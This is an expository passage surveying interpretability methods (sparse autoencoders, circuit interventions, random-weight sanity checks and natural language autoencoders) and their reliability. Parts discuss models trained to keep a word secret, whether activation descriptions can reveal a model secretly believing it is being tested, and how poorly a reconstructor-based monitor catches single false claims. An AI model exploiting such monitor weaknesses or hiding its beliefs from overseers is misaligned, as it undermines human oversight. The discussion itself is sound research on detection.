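Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what calculation a trained network performs by studying its activations, the numbers it computes internally for a particular input. Their methods are post-modeling, but their goal is transparency, chiefly decomposability, because they want to find out what the parts of the network mean. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats saliency maps, attention visualizations and written reasons as useful clues. For a mechanistic explanation, researchers must also change the network and check that it responds as the explanation predicts.

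A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a task. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe one that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated an internal feature associated with Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This result supports the explanation that the model used the Texas feature to reach its answer, because the replacement could have left the answer unchanged.

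Early researchers looked for meaning in individual neurons, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that a network's representations do not always line up with them. One neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these features by approximating each list of activations x as

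x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, or fixed pattern of activations, and each z is the strength of that pattern for the current input. Training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most of the strengths, which cannot be negative, to zero. After training, a person or a language model looks at the texts where each direction is strongest and names the direction. Šekrst and Geld point out that the training does not reward directions for being readable.

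The Dallas explanation also depended on a stand-in, a network that researchers had trained to imitate the original with more readable parts, so the explanation has something in common with a surrogate model. The test was partly independent of the stand-in because the original model produced the answer "Sacramento". Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that replacing words with synonyms often changed which features of such stand-ins were most active. The original models sometimes changed their predictions too, so the stand-ins do not explain all of this instability.

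Interventions also have limits. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a network into another and see whether the output changes. *Position* (2026) lists assumptions that such studies often leave unstated, including that the identified circuit contains every path that matters. Networks can have backup paths, so disabling a path that was in use may leave the output unchanged.

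### Features found in random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it had not corrected for the number of brain locations tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this result to studies in which saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

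Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran such a test on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models and on copies with random weights. A language model then described each feature and used the description to judge whether the right words had been marked in examples. In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models.

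A random network still responds to the same word in a similar way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "carrot" in a network that has learned nothing. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word new random numbers, the scores fell to near chance. They also found that features in the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words, while features in the trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers.

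The test therefore shows that a good description score is not evidence of learned computation, though the features of trained networks may still be meaningful. *SAEBench* (2025) found only a slight advantage for a trained network on automatic descriptions but a clear advantage on most measures that used known labels.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the language model intact and fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values.

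| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of the partly random versions could still turn each direction by up to 37 degrees from its starting point, so some real learning was possible. The researchers' other experiment avoids this problem by using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder reconstructed 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43% of the features. Real activations may have a different structure, but an autoencoder can evidently reconstruct its input well without finding the features that produced it.

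### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two modified copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a list of activations h and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to calculate the original numbers. Training minimizes the average of

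‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the reconstruction. Nothing in this formula requires readable English, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text written by Claude. During later training, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to that style.

Natural language autoencoders are even harder to classify. They use a model's activations, as mechanistic interpretability does, but their output is a text explanation from a second model, which Lipton would call post-hoc. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), described the method as turning Claude's "thoughts into text".

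The descriptions have led to real discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the reply. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. In another test, the model was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, converted the change into activations and added it to the model, which changed the rhyme about half the time. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the method on models trained to keep a word secret and recovered the word from most of them.

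Šekrst and Geld object that reconstruction checks only whether a description identifies the activations. Suppose a description mentions words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor, in which case the score would be just as high without the second. A false claim could also score well if its wording led the reconstructor to similar activations.

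Two experiments support this objection. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares an autoencoder trained normally with one started from descriptions that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. The normal one recovered 70% of the variation in the activations and the other 68%. Yet only 7.6% of the normal autoencoder's claims about the text were plausible, and 0.7% of the other's. Both probably scored well on reconstruction partly because they usually quoted the last word correctly, and that word matters a great deal for it. The experiment used one fairly small model. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was more accurate, with 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details judged plausible.

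*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used a reconstructor to judge descriptions of activations. The reconstructor ranked the right description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed from the right description by a single false claim, it ranked the right one higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 such cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, this result is hard to distinguish from guessing.

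Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions contain invented details. They recommend looking for repeated themes and checking any hypothesis by another method, as they did with the Russian replies. Šekrst and Geld answer that no independent check exists for the cases that matter most, such as whether a model secretly believes it is being tested. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the test scenarios more realistic, the descriptions mentioned testing less often. This suggests that the descriptions track some real difference, but the model might be responding to artificial wording without having any belief about tests. Even then, the descriptions would help a developer make tests more realistic, but they would not be enough to accuse a model of deception.

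Šekrst and Geld propose three safeguards that would make the method more useful: testing a sample of claims by changing the model, separating text that identifies an activation from text that describes what the activation does, and reporting how often checkable claims are wrong. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) presents a different training method, which slowed the growth of unsupported details while keeping the descriptions useful for predicting behaviour.

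### What to ask of a method

The timing of a method does not settle whether its explanations are faithful. Attention weights and concept scores exist before the prediction and can mislead, while a post-hoc comparison of two leaves in a decision tree can be exactly right. A better classification would record the answers to these questions:

- What does the explanation claim: that the output depends on a feature, that the model performs a certain calculation, or that something is true of the world?
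- Does it come from the calculation that produced the output, or from a second model?
- What result would prove it wrong, and has anyone looked for that result?
- Would the method give a similar explanation for a network with random weights?
- For which inputs does the explanation hold?

The table applies the second and third questions to six methods.

| Method | Stage | Source of the explanation | A result that would count against it |
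|---|---|---|---|
| Short rule list | In-modeling | The model's own rules | The quoted rule is not the one that applied |
| Attention weights | In-modeling | One step of the calculation | Removing the top words leaves the prediction unchanged |
| Concept scores | In-modeling | A middle step with names chosen by people | Rounding the scores changes the predictions |
| LIME | Post-modeling | A linear stand-in | The stand-in is wrong about new altered copies |
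| Circuit | Post-modeling | Parts of the network, often seen through a stand-in | Changing a part does not have the predicted effect |
| Natural language autoencoder | Post-modeling | A second language model | Changing the activation does not have the effect the description implies |

An explanation that quotes the wrong rule is wrong, but a prediction that stays the same when the cited reason is removed is weaker evidence of an error, because the model may have had a second reason for it. Attention weights are closer to circuits than to short rule lists in how people can check them, because a reader has to run experiments on the model to find out what attention weights or circuits mean.
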